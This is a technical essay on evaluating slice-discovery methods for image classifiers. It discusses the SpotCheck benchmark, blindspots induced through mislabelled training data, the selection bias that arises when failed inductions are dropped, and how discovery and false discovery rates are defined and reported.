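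Plumb and colleagues point out another error, which more images don't fix. A narrower group inside the slice may cause the whole gap. For example, a slice might contain 100 photographs of elephants with people, 25 of which show somebody riding the elephant. If the model misses all 25 and finds 68 of the other 75, its recall is 68% on the slice. If its recall is 90% outside the slice, the slice passes a check that requires a 20-point gap. But the real blindspot is "elephants with riders", because the model does about as well on the other elephants with people as it does elsewhere. A slice-discovery method that returned exactly the photographs with riders would be right, but the test would count it as having found only a quarter of the blindspot.

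Something like this may have happened with a blindspot that earlier research reported for photographs of tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding the fish. Plumb and colleagues collected new pictures, and the model recognised 40 of 40 tench in people's hands, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. They concluded that the model had trouble with underwater pictures and that the original description was too broad. But with 40 pictures of each kind, the difference between 39 and 35 could easily be chance.

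Researchers can look for narrower groups by splitting the slice along every other label they have, but COCO has no label for riding. A near-zero accuracy like SpotCheck's rules out a failure confined to a narrower group, because a model that gets almost everything in the slice wrong must be failing on all parts of it.

### Do mislabelled blindspots resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots caused by wrong labels differ from those that arise on their own. They concede that a blindspot in practice is unlikely to consist entirely of mislabeled images. Natural failures also seem to have other causes most of the time. Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 examples from published research and classify seven as correlation slices, five as rare slices and only one as a noisy-label slice. Although the list covers only what researchers happened to report, and wrong labels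 may be harder to notice than a missing chest drain, one in 13 is still a strikingly low proportion.

Mislabelled blindspots may also be unusually easy to find. A network has to distinguish elephants with people from other elephants to get only the first group wrong, so training rewards it for representing the group that the slice-discovery method will look for. Jones and colleagues found evidence of this when they froze their trained disease classifiers and retrained only the last layer to predict the patient's group. Classifiers trained with wrong labels for one group had encoded information about the group, and they encoded more of it when the images contained more. Classifiers trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two amounts. A test with mislabelled blindspots may therefore overstate how well methods such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot work, since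 they search the tested model's own embeddings.

Wang and colleagues report scores on the Domino paper's test cases that are consistent with this. They compare Domino with their own method, InfEmbed, which groups test images by the training images that influenced the model's answers. Each score is the average share of the ten top-ranked images in a returned group that belonged to the true slice.

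| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medical time series | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Medical time series | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Noisy-label slices were the easiest to find in five of the six rows. The tested model's embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because Domino does not use them. Differences between the slices other than the cause of the failure may also contribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues found rare slices harder even with simulated predictions, where the cause of the failure has no effect, and attributed this to the small number of images in such slices.

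Mislabelling is the most reliable way to give a model a chosen blindspot, and it suits experiments that vary one factor at a time, such as the number of blindspots. Correlation slices are a better test of how many natural failures a method would find, because most documented natural failures are caused by correlations.

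## What to do when the intended failure does not appear

Suppose an experimenter tries to plant 40 blindspots, 30 of them appear in the trained models, and a slice-discovery method finds 24 of those 30. The method's discovery rate is 24/30, or 0.80. Without checking which blindspots appeared, the experimenter would divide by 40 and report 0.60, wrongly counting the ten that don't exist as misses.

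Skipping the check can also make a method look better than it is. Blindspot precision depends only on which images a group contains, not on how the model performs on them. If the model recognises zebras as well as any other animal, a group of zebra photographs still counts as a correct discovery of the intended blindspot "zebras". Clustering tends to produce such groups whether or not the model fails on them, because zebras look alike. In this invented example, method B matches six of the ten absent blindspots, while method A matches none.

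| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 30 real blindspots | 24 | 21 |
| Matched among the 10 absent ones | 0 | 6 |
| Score without an induction check | 24/40 = 0.60 | 27/40 = 0.68 |
| Discovery rate | 24/30 = 0.80 | 21/30 = 0.70 |

Without the check, B looks like the better method, and its six false alarms also disappear from its false discovery rate.

The risk is greatest when the known slices come from how someone built a dataset. Konforti and colleagues treat land birds on water as a known error slice of Waterbirds because land birds mostly appear on land in that dataset. They also report that the model classifies about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. Whether this slice is a blindspot depends on the model's accuracy on the other birds. If that accuracy is 95%, the gap is about 15 points, which is enough for the 10-point check in the Domino paper but not for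 the 20-point check that Plumb and colleagues used on photographs.

### How many configurations survived

Plumb and colleagues dropped every COCO configuration in which the model failed to learn even one of its intended blindspots, leaving 65 of 90. The table shows how many they kept out of each ten.

| Task | One blindspot | Two blindspots | Three blindspots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 8 | 7 | 25 of 30 |
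| Furniture | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 of 30 |
| Vehicles | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 of 30 |
| All tasks | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 65 of 90 |

Most of the decline in the bottom row follows from the all-or-nothing rule. If models learned each blindspot at the single-blindspot success rate of 0.87, they would learn both of two blindspots 75% of the time and all three of three 65% of the time. The observed rates were 67% and 63%, and chance easily explains differences of that size.

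However, the rule probably led Plumb and colleagues to discard more working blindspots than failed ones. The 25 dropped configurations contained 57 intended blindspots. Each configuration had at least one blindspot that failed to appear, so at least 25 of the 57 were absent and up to 32 were present. At a success rate of 0.87, the likely split is about 27 absent and 30 present.

On OpenImages they kept 48 of 49 configurations: 9 of 9 with one blindspot, 19 of 20 with two and 20 of 20 with three. The same passage gives the starting number as 56, which is probably a slip, because the reported success rate of 98% fits 48 of 49, whereas 48 of 56 would be 86%. Their table of OpenImages scores is labelled as covering all 49, so it may include the failed configuration. That would change an average discovery rate by at most about two points.

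### How the losses entangle number and narrowness

Plumb and colleagues drew the number of blindspots and their narrowness independently, so about half the intended blindspots were narrow regardless of how many a model was meant to have. The proportions were different among the blindspots that were successfully induced.

| Blindspots per model | Narrow share, as published | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
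| One | 0.54 | 14 of 26 |
| Two | 0.47 | 19 of 40 |
| Three | 0.40 | 23 of 57 |

The last column is reconstructed on the assumption that the shares refer to the 65 kept configurations, which contain 26, 40 and 57 blindspots. Under that assumption, no other whole numbers give the published figures.

This mixes the effects of the two factors (confounding), which drawing them independently was meant to prevent. A hypothetical method that finds 60% of broad blindspots and 30% of narrow ones, however many the model has, should score the same in every row. With these shares, its discovery rate would instead rise from 0.44 for one blindspot to 0.46 for two and 0.48 for three. If a method really did get worse with more blindspots, the imbalance would hide part of the decline.

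Plumb and colleagues attribute the trend to the models, which they say become less likely to learn narrow blindspots as the number of intended blindspots rises. The evidence for this is weak. If the reconstructed counts are right, a standard test for trend gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a trend at least this strong, in either direction, would appear by chance in roughly one experiment in four.

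Nor does it help to point out that narrow blindspots are harder to induce. Let a broad blindspot succeed with probability b and a narrow one with probability n, regardless of what else the experimenter plants in the same model. Among models that learned everything, the narrow share is then

n / (n + b),

and the number of blindspots does not appear in the formula. With n = 0.80 and b = 0.92, for instance, the share is 0.47 for one, two or three blindspots. The kept configurations as a whole have 56 narrow blindspots out of 123, or 0.46, which fits a constant share well. A real trend would require narrow blindspots to become especially hard to learn in the company of others. The difficulty of narrow blindspots also can't explain why their share among single-blindspot models is above one half.

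So the trend may well be noise. Whatever its cause, the imbalance distorts the comparison, because the invented method's scores depend on which blindspots are in each row. A larger experiment would remove a chance imbalance, but not one that arose because some combinations are harder to induce.

Dropping configurations distorts comparisons between methods much less than comparisons between numbers of blindspots, because every method searches the same models. Plumb and colleagues warn that the configurations they kept contain more broad blindspots than narrow ones, which favours methods that are good at finding broad ones. But the discovery rate is an average over configurations, and in the reconstruction the average configuration is 48% narrow instead of 50%. This shifts a method's score by at most two points, and by less unless the method finds every broad blindspot and no narrow one.

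### What social scientists know about dropping failures

Survey researchers face a similar problem. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several randomly assigned texts and then answer a question that checks whether they took it in. Researchers often drop those who answer wrongly. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this can cause serious bias. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if different texts cause different kinds of people to fail the question, the groups are no longer alike after those people are dropped.

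The induction check, too, is a measurement made after the experimenter has assigned the factors. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that comparing only cases with the same result on a post-treatment measurement generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves that result unchanged. In its example, an effective treatment may save more weak patients than the control does. The treated survivors are then weaker on average, so comparing only survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

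Dropping the cases where the intended blindspot did not appear probably makes narrow blindspots look easier to find, relative to broad ones, than they are. Narrow blindspots fail to appear more often, so those that remain are a more select group and are probably easier to discover. Jones and colleagues found with medical images that wrong labels do little harm to a group that the network can't tell apart from the others. Methods such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which search the network's own embeddings, would also have trouble finding such a group.

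Aronow and colleagues' advice to analyse experiments without discarding anybody doesn't carry over directly to blindspots that could not be induced. Someone who misread a text still has an opinion to measure, but no method can find or miss a blindspot that isn't there, and dividing by all 40 intended blindspots gives the misleading 0.60 again. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) reports a similar dilution in simulated surveys, where including inattentive respondents pulled the estimated effect towards zero. Keeping only respondents who passed three attention checks before the treatment also gave biased results when the checks were inaccurate, though the bias shrank as accuracy improved. The accuracy of the induction check depends mostly on having enough test images from the slice, so adding images reduces one source of bias, but not the bias from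 losing the hard cases.

### Holding one factor fixed

Plumb and colleagues dealt with the confounding by building two more sets of configurations, which they call conditioned pools. In each pool, one factor varies and the other stays fixed.

In the experiments that varied the number of blindspots, they used only broad ones. They first trained models with a single object category as the intended blindspot and found 22 categories for which the blindspot appeared. They then combined these categories into 30 pairs and 30 triples, which brought the total to 82 configurations. The intended blindspots appeared in every pair and triple.

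The narrowness experiment used one blindspot per model and compared the 22 broad blindspots with narrow ones built on the same categories. Twelve of the 60 narrow blindspots could not be induced, which left 48 narrow and 22 broad blindspots, or 70 configurations.

The appendix also lists 84 for the first pool and 24 broad blindspots for the second, but the sums are 82 and 22. COCO has 24 categories in the three tasks (ten animals, eight vehicles and six pieces of furniture), so the larger figures probably include two categories that failed on their own.

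The first pool also suggests why induction fails. Its 60 pairs and triples involved 150 blindspots, and all of them were induced. If broad blindspots failed by chance during training, at the rate suggested by two failures out of 24, about a dozen of the 150 should have failed. It looks as though some categories can be induced and others can't, at least with this network and this treatment. If so, retraining the same configuration from a different random start would rarely help. The result is also evidence against blindspots interfering with each other, although only for broad ones.

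Conditioned pools are a sensible fix, but their results apply only to categories that could be induced. The first pool doesn't cover models with several narrow blindspots, and the second doesn't cover narrow blindspots in models that have others, so neither can show whether having several blindspots hurts methods more when the blindspots are narrow. The extra pools also require more training, bringing the total for COCO to more than 230 models.

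The second pool still has a selection problem because the models did not learn 12 of its 60 narrow blindspots, but the effect on the detection rate can be bounded. Suppose a method finds 24 of the remaining 48, a rate of 0.50. If the models had learned the other 12 too, the rate would have been between 24/60 = 0.40, if the method missed them all, and 36/60 = 0.60, if it found them all. The lower end is more plausible if blindspots that are hard to induce are also hard to find. If a comparison between narrow and broad blindspots has the same result at both limits, the missing cases can't have reversed it.

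### The options compared

Conditioned pools require new models. An experimenter who already has trained models, some without the intended failures, has several other options.

| Response | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole configuration | Published practice: Plumb and colleagues, Eyuboglu and colleagues | Loses working blindspots along with failed ones |
| Drop only the absent blindspot | Suggested here | Changes the number of blindspots after the fact |
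| Induce more strongly | Published in part | Makes the failures less natural |
| Simulate the predictions | Published practice: Eyuboglu and colleagues | Leaves no network whose embeddings a method could search |
| Stratify or reweight | Suggested here for slice discovery; standard in survey statistics | Small groups; assumes that lost cases resemble kept ones |
| Keep the model as a control for false alarms | Suggested here; Repantis and colleagues do something similar | Needs good evidence that the failure is absent |

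Dropping the whole configuration is the safest choice for the false discovery rate, because it leaves no half-learned blindspots that could be counted as either real or false. It is wasteful when models have several blindspots, as the COCO counts show, because the blindspots that were successfully induced are dropped too.

If an experimenter drops only the absent blindspot, a model that was meant to have three blindspots but learned two counts as a model with two. About 153 of the 180 intended COCO blindspots would then remain instead of 123. But these models differ slightly from models that were meant to have two, because their training data still contain wrong labels for the third slice, and those labels may have had some effect. With a 20-point threshold, a slice with a gap of 15 points counts as absent, although the model does worse on it. A group that matches such a slice is neither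 a correct discovery nor a false alarm, so it is best to leave it out of both rates. The score for models with three blindspots should come only from those that learned all three.

When the intended failure does not appear, the experimenter can strengthen the induction. In SpotCheck, a higher share of wrong labels was enough. On COCO the labels were already all wrong, so the experimenter would have to try something else, such as requiring more than the 100 training images that Plumb and colleagues set as their minimum, or showing the network the mislabelled images more often. These are suggestions and may not work. Lowering the threshold of the induction check from 20 points to 10 would also raise the success rate, but only by accepting weaker failures, without changing the model. The experimenter should fix the threshold before looking at the results.

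Induction can't fail when the predictions are simulated. Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with random draws from a probability distribution. For natural images, they set the rate of correct answers in both classes to 40% inside the slice and 75% outside, so the gap is always about 35 points, apart from sampling noise. But without a trained model, methods that search the tested model's own embeddings can't be run, and random draws can't reproduce a real network's tendency to get some members of a slice wrong more often than others.

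*GH-ESD* avoids inducing failures in another way. It pools the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, and researchers define the benchmark's slices by looking for patterns in those errors. No intended failure can be missing, because the researchers saw the errors before they defined the slices. However, this introduces a different selection effect, since the benchmark can only contain patterns the researchers noticed.

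Stratifying means scoring narrow and broad blindspots separately for each number of blindspots, then averaging the two scores with equal weights. For the invented method above, this gives (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45 in every row, which is correct. But the groups become small. With only 14 narrow blindspots in single-blindspot models, a measured rate of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way.

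Reweighting uses all the data at once, giving each kept blindspot a weight of one divided by the success rate for its kind. If 80% of narrow blindspots and 92% of broad ones succeed, the weights are 1.25 and 1.09. The 56 narrow blindspots then count as 70 and the 67 broad ones as 73, which nearly restores the intended even split. This corrects the mix, but the narrow blindspots that succeeded now also represent those that failed. If the failed ones would have been harder to find, the corrected score is still too high, and weights based on narrowness alone cannot fix that.

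### Failed inductions as controls

A model that didn't learn its intended blindspot can still be useful. The experimenter has a precise description of a slice on which the model does not fail, and can test whether the slice-discovery method reports that slice anyway. In the opening example, method B would have reported six of ten such slices and method A none. Excluding the models would have hidden this difference.

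Repantis and colleagues created related controls for a language model. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether the answer requires a long chain of lookups, and selects those for which the model's error rates differ by more than chance would explain. It then checks each selected property on unused questions. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times. After a shuffle, the errors are unrelated to the properties, so any pattern JANUS reports is false. On their three sets of questions, it reported at least one false pattern in 3.3%, 2.6% and 8.5% of the shuffles. Without the check on unused questions, the figures were 11.0%, 9.9% and 23.0%.

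An experimenter could produce as many controls as needed by shuffling an image classifier's errors among the images. But a trained network's errors tend to fall on images that resemble each other, and shuffling removes this pattern. A model in which the intended failure did not appear keeps the pattern, so it is probably a harder test of whether a method raises false alarms.

To use a model as a control, the experimenter needs positive evidence that its gap on the slice is small. Failing a 20-point check doesn't provide that evidence, because the model could still have a gap of 15 points, which is a real weakness. If the model's recall on the slice is 90%, measuring it to within five points either way takes about 140 test images from the slice, and many narrow COCO blindspots may have fewer.

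Some methods return groups whatever model they are given. Domino, for example, fits 25 clusters and returns those with the highest concentration of mistakes. For such methods, the rank of the group that matches the absent blindspot is more informative than whether the group appears at all.

A method can also have a low false-alarm rate because it reports very little. In simulations where the only real pattern was a 15-percentage-point difference in error rates, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time at the sample sizes Repantis and colleagues used. Evaluations should therefore report false alarms on the control models alongside the discovery rate on the models with blindspots.

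### What to report

To judge the effect of failed inductions, readers need to know how many there were and of what kind. For the Domino paper, they have to guess from the difference between its 1,235 cases with trained models and its 1,603 with simulated predictions. The difference is largest for chest X-rays, with 15 trained cases against 55 simulated ones for rare slices, 176 against 352 for correlation slices and 30 against 55 for noisy labels. If all the missing cases were failed inductions, induction succeeded for only 27% of the rare slices, about half the rate for the other two kinds, and the rare slices that remained would be a highly selected group. But the gap may have other causes, as with the natural images.

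A short table would settle such questions. It should list the blindspots the model learned separately from those the experimenter kept, since the two differ under an all-or-nothing rule, and include a row for every level of every factor the test compares. The table below does this for the COCO configurations. Its ranges follow from the published counts and the fact that each dropped configuration contains at least one failed blindspot. The figures for broad and narrow also rely on the reconstruction above.

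| Factor | Configurations attempted | Configurations kept | Blindspots attempted | Blindspots induced | Blindspots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blindspot | 30 | 26 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Two blindspots | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 to 50 | 40 |
| Three blindspots | 30 | 19 | 90 | 57 to 79 | 57 |
| Animals | 30 | 25 | 60 | 47 to 55 | 47 |
| Furniture | 30 | 19 | 60 | 35 to 49 | 35 |
| Vehicles | 30 | 21 | 60 | 41 to 51 | 41 |
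| Broad | Mixed | Mixed | Not published | Not published | 67 |
| Narrow | Mixed | Mixed | Not published | Not published | 56 |
| All | 90 | 65 | 180 | 123 to 155 | 123 |

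## Computing the discovery rate and the false discovery rate

Once the experimenter knows which blindspots a model has, they can score a slice-discovery method by comparing the groups of images it returns with the images in each blindspot. Plumb and colleagues first match each returned group to a true blindspot, then measure how much of each blindspot the matching groups contain, and finally count discoveries and false discoveries.

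In an invented example, a model that detects animals has two true blindspots. Blindspot A consists of 100 test photographs of zebras, and blindspot B consists of 60 of elephants with people. A slice-discovery method returns five non-overlapping groups of photographs, ranked from H1 to H5.

| Group | Images | In A | In B | In neither | Precision for A | Precision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
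| H1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| H2 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| H3 | 60 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| H4 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| H5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

### Matching groups to blindspots

The last two columns give blindspot precision, the share of a group H that lies inside a true blindspot T:

BP(H, T) = |H ∩ T| / |H|.

The bars count images, and H ∩ T means the images that are in both sets. If the precision is 1, every image in the group fits the description of a known blindspot, so the group is coherent and the model does badly on it. (The second part can fail on COCO, where a model may still recognise many of the images in a blindspot. A group made up only of those images would also have a precision of 1.)

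Few groups match a blindspot perfectly, so a group H belongs to a blindspot T if its precision BP(H, T) is at least a threshold λp. For drawn images, Plumb and colleagues set λp to 0.8. With this threshold, H1 and H2 belong to A, and H4 belongs to B. H3 belongs to neither, because only two thirds of its images are in B.

The threshold is the same for common and rare blindspots. A rule that only required a group to do better than chance would be most lenient for the rarest blindspots, where the pattern is hardest to see among the other images. Suppose the test set has 2,000 images, so that B makes up 3% of it. If one in seven of a group's images came from B, that would be almost five times the share expected by chance, but someone who looked through 21 of them would typically see three elephants with people and 18 other things. Plumb and colleagues cite real results this noisy from GEORGE,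 an earlier slice-discovery method.

### Adding up the groups

Precision does not measure how much of the blindspot a group contains. A single zebra photograph has a precision of 1 for A, and even a larger group can suggest too narrow a conclusion. Plumb and colleagues found examples in the Domino paper. For the blindspot "people wearing glasses", the images returned were of men wearing glasses, and for "smiling people", they were of smiling women. All these images lie inside the blindspots, but they could easily lead a reader to believe that the model has a gender bias.

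The next measure is therefore blindspot recall. Let U be the union of all the groups that belong to T, meaning every image that is in at least one of them. Then

BR(T) = |U ∩ T| / |T|,

and the groups cover T if BR(T) ≥ λr, where λr is a second threshold, also 0.8 for drawn images. H1 and H2 together contain 85 of the 100 images in A, so its recall is 0.85 and they cover it. Only H4 belongs to B, and it contains 18 of the 60 images, a recall of 0.30. The 40 elephants in H3 don't count towards B, because H3 does not belong to it.

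Without the union, the method would have found nothing, since H1 alone has a recall of 0.45 and H2 of 0.40. Suppose that H1 shows mostly zebras without people and H2 mostly zebras with people. Someone who sees both groups can work out that the model fails on zebras in general, but this step would be hard to automate. Plumb and colleagues report that some methods work on SpotCheck only if groups can be combined in this way. They found the same situation in photographs, where a model did badly on cups when there was no dining table. These cups formed several distinct groups in the model's embeddings, including cups in bathrooms, bedrooms and sports stadiums, and one had to merge the groups to reach the general description.

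The allowance needs a limit on the number of groups. Without one, a method could return every misclassified image as its own group. If the model's only errors are in its blindspots, each group would have a precision of 1 and together they would contain every failure, so the method would get a perfect score without sorting the errors at all. Plumb and colleagues rule this out by letting each method return at most ten groups.

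### The two rates

With M true blindspots T₁, …, T_M and K returned groups H₁, …, H_K, the rates are

discovery rate = (1/M) Σₘ 1[BR(Tₘ) ≥ λr],

false discovery rate = (1/K) Σₖ 1[maxₘ BP(Hₖ, Tₘ) < λp].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sums are counts. The groups cover one of two blindspots, which gives a discovery rate of 0.5. H3 and H5 belong to no blindspot, so the false discovery rate over the whole list is 2/5, or 0.4.

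Those two false discoveries have little in common. H5 contains no known failure. H3 consists almost entirely of known failures, 55 images out of 60, but it mixes two blindspots, so that a reader would struggle to say what the images share. Plumb and colleagues have a way of telling such cases apart. They sort the images of each missed blindspot into those the method did not return, those it found, those in a group that merges several blindspots, and those in a group with too many images from outside all the blindspots. For B the counts are 2, 18, 40 and 0, so merging explains the miss. Among the four methods they tested, merged groups held between 33% and 57% of the images in missed blindspots, on average. A false discovery in SpotCheck is therefore often a confusion between real failures. (SpotCheck's rule against ambiguous sets of blindspots ensures that such a group is not just another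 correct way of dividing up the failures.)

A score that pools all the groups would hide the mixing. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) uses such a score to test Slice Finder, a tool for finding slices in tables such as census records. Because slices may overlap, it compares the union of all returned slices with the union of all planted ones. In the zebra example, the 205 returned images include 158 of the 160 images in blindspots A and B, so pooled precision is 0.77 and pooled recall is 0.99. Their harmonic mean, which the paper calls accuracy, is 0.87. This score is high even though a reader of the list would learn about the zebras but see little of the elephants.

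The false discovery rate also has a weakness, because it counts groups rather than separate problems. If H1 is split into five groups of ten images, each with nine zebras from A, all five belong to A. The list now has nine groups, and the false discovery rate falls from 0.40 to 2/9, or 0.22, although the reader has learned nothing more. In *HiBug2* (2025), repairing one failing slice also improved the model on slices that shared a property with it, so a long list of correct groups may come from only a few underlying faults.

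### How much the thresholds matter

The table shows the same five groups scored with different thresholds, using one value for both λp and λr.

| Both thresholds | Groups that belong to a blindspot | Recall of A | Recall of B | Discovery rate | False discovery rate, all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | H1, H2, H4 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
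| 0.9 | H1, H4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 changes only the status of H3, whose precision is 0.67. H3 then belongs to B, so its 40 elephants count, recall rises from 18/60 to 58/60, and both rates change. At 0.9, H2 misses the threshold by about one percentage point, and the method loses its only discovery. Averaging over many models smooths out such jumps, but it can still favour a method whose groups typically have a precision just above the chosen threshold.

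Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5 on COCO because blindspots are harder to discover in real photographs, and used 0.5 for precision and 0.3 for recall on OpenImages. This keeps the scores from all falling close to zero, but it changes what counts as a discovery. On OpenImages, a method can discover a blindspot with a single group in which half the images show something else and which contains less than a third of the blindspot. Discovery rates from the three datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and the drop from drawings to photographs would be larger if the thresholds had stayed the same. A precision threshold of exactly 0.5 also allows one group to belong to two blindspots at once, as happened with the circles and text. Above 0.5, a group can belong to only one of several blindspots that share no images.

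The right thresholds depend on how the groups will be used. Someone who inspects each group carefully can tolerate more noise than someone who feeds the groups directly into a program that retrains the model. Researchers could publish the rates for several pairs of thresholds, which takes almost no extra work because the groups stay the same. According to *GH-ESD*, earlier studies mostly scored only the precision of each group's top-ranked images. This removes the recall threshold, but also the protection it gives against conclusions that are too narrow.

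Comparisons across papers need the same care. *HiBug2* reports finding no standard evaluation process for these methods, and tests with the same name can differ. For example, Wang and colleagues compared their method with PlaneSpot on a version of SpotCheck with four free attributes, whereas the original has six to eight.

### Counting only the top of the list

The false discovery rate of 0.4 above covers all five groups, but SpotCheck's published rates cover only part of each list. No SpotCheck model has more than three blindspots, while a method may return ten groups. If a method's first two groups cover a model's only blindspot and the other eight match no blindspot, the rate over the whole list is 0.8, even though the method ranked the correct groups first. Plumb and colleagues chose the long list deliberately and did not want to penalise methods for it, so they count false discoveries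 only among the top u groups, where u is the number needed to reach the discovery rate of the full list.

At thresholds of 0.8, the zebra example reaches its final discovery rate of 0.5 after H1 and H2, so u is 2. Both groups belong to A, so the false discovery rate is 0 instead of 0.4. If the method had ranked H5 first, u would be 3 and the false discovery rate would be 1/3.

The convention usefully rewards a good ranking, but it assumes that the reader stops at exactly the right point. Only someone who already knows the true blindspots can calculate u. A developer with an ordinary model cannot tell after H2 that the useful part of the list is over, and will go on to H3 and H5.

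It can also make a better method look worse. Suppose the order is H1, H2, H5, H3, H4. The method covers only A, u is 2, and the false discovery rate is 0. Now suppose H3 contained only its 40 elephants. H3 would then belong to B, the groups would cover both blindspots, and the discovery rate would double to 1.0. But reaching that rate takes all five groups, including H5, so the false discovery rate would rise from 0 to 0.2. Computed over the whole list, the false discovery rate would instead fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

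For the same reason, the rate tends to rise with the number of blindspots even if the list is equally good. If the third group is always false and each blindspot takes one group to cover, a model with one blindspot has a u of 1 and a rate of 0, and a model with three has a u of 4 and a rate of 0.25. Plumb and colleagues found higher false discovery rates in models with more blindspots, and take this as a sign that the methods perform worse there. Some of the increase may occur only because the count goes further down the list.

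### Leaving out models where the method found nothing

If a method covers no blindspot, u has no sensible value, so Plumb and colleagues leave that configuration out of the method's average false discovery rate. Each method's rate is therefore averaged over a different set of models, which excludes those where it covered no blindspot.

Suppose two methods each search ten models, five easy and five hard, and return five groups per model. On the easy models, both methods find every blindspot and return no false groups. On the hard models, the stronger method finds the blindspots but one in five of its groups is false, while all of the weaker method's groups are false. False groups are counted over the full lists here so that the other convention doesn't affect the comparison.

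| | Stronger method | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False discovery rate without the zero cases | 0.1 | 0 |
| False discovery rate over all ten models | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the zero cases, the weaker method has the better false discovery rate.

Something close to this appears in SpotCheck's own tuning results. Plumb and colleagues tried Barlow at different tree depths on 20 configurations. At a depth of three it had an average discovery rate of 0.07 and a false discovery rate of 0.0. At the depth they eventually chose, 11, the rates were 0.48 and 0.07. On the false discovery rate alone the shallow tree wins, but that perfect score comes from at most four of the 20 models. (An average of 0.07 over 20 models adds up to about 1.4, and a model that counts at all contributes at least 1/3.)

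In the main experiment, PlaneSpot's average discovery rate was 0.88, so it can have scored zero on at most 12 of the 100 models. Barlow's average was 0.43, so it could have scored zero on as many as 57, and on at least about 18 if roughly a third of the models had each number of blindspots. Models with a single blindspot are the most likely to drop out, because one miss brings their discovery rate to zero.

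The discovery rate can be zero even when some groups belong to blindspots. At thresholds of 0.9, H1 and H4 in the zebra example still belong to blindspots, but they cover neither blindspot. The false discovery rate over the list would be 0.6, but SpotCheck's convention would discard that value.

### Rates for someone who reads the whole list

Fixing the length of the list removes the problem that both conventions solve. The next table shows the scores for the zebra example, at thresholds of 0.8, when readers stop after one group, two groups and so on, first with the original ranking and then with H5 moved to the top.

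| Groups read | Discovery rate, H5 last | False discovery rate, H5 last | Discovery rate, H5 first | False discovery rate, H5 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The bottom row shows the result for someone who reads everything, so it does not depend on the ranking. The rows above it show how much a good ranking helps someone with less time. Every cell has a value, even where the discovery rate is zero, so each method's results can be averaged over all the models.

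For SpotCheck, rates after three, five and ten groups would probably be enough. The rate after ten groups will look harsh when a model has only one blindspot, but it is equally harsh for every method that returns all ten, and a method that stops early because it has nothing more to report would deserve its advantage. Readers would also want to know how many of the false groups are mixtures like H3, since those still point to images on which the model fails, and on how many models the method discovered nothing. SpotCheck's current rate could be reported alongside these as a measure of ranking, and renamed to make that clear.

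### The false discovery rate in statistics

Statisticians use the same term for something that a procedure keeps below a chosen limit. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, consider a researcher who tests m null hypotheses, each stating that some effect is absent. The researcher rejects R of them, and V of those rejections are mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected value of the share of mistakes,

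FDR = E(V/R),

with V/R set to 0 when R is 0, because somebody who reports nothing makes no false claim. In an ordinary experiment nobody can observe V, so the researcher cannot compute the share, but can keep its average over repeated experiments below a limit q. To do so, one sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/m)q, and rejects the first i hypotheses. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the effect is absent.) Benjamini and Hochberg prove that this works when the tests are independent.

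Their example is a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 comparisons, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. With q = 0.05, the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, is below its limit of 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.0133, and no larger p-value is below its own limit, so the procedure accepts four effects, including a reduction in deaths. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any mistake, uses a limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 for every comparison and accepts only three effects, excluding the reduction in deaths.

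In SpotCheck, the experimenter knows which groups are false and counts them afterwards, but no procedure limits their number. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the false share of one actual list the false discovery proportion and reserves "rate" for its expected value. In those terms, SpotCheck measures a proportion for each model. Its average over randomly generated models estimates an expected proportion, but only for models in which the method found at least one true blindspot. Benjamini and Hochberg considered a conditional version, restricted to experiments with at least one rejection, but decided against it because it always equals 1 when no effect exists, so no procedure can control it. SpotCheck's condition is more generous to the methods because it also excludes models for which a method reported only false groups.

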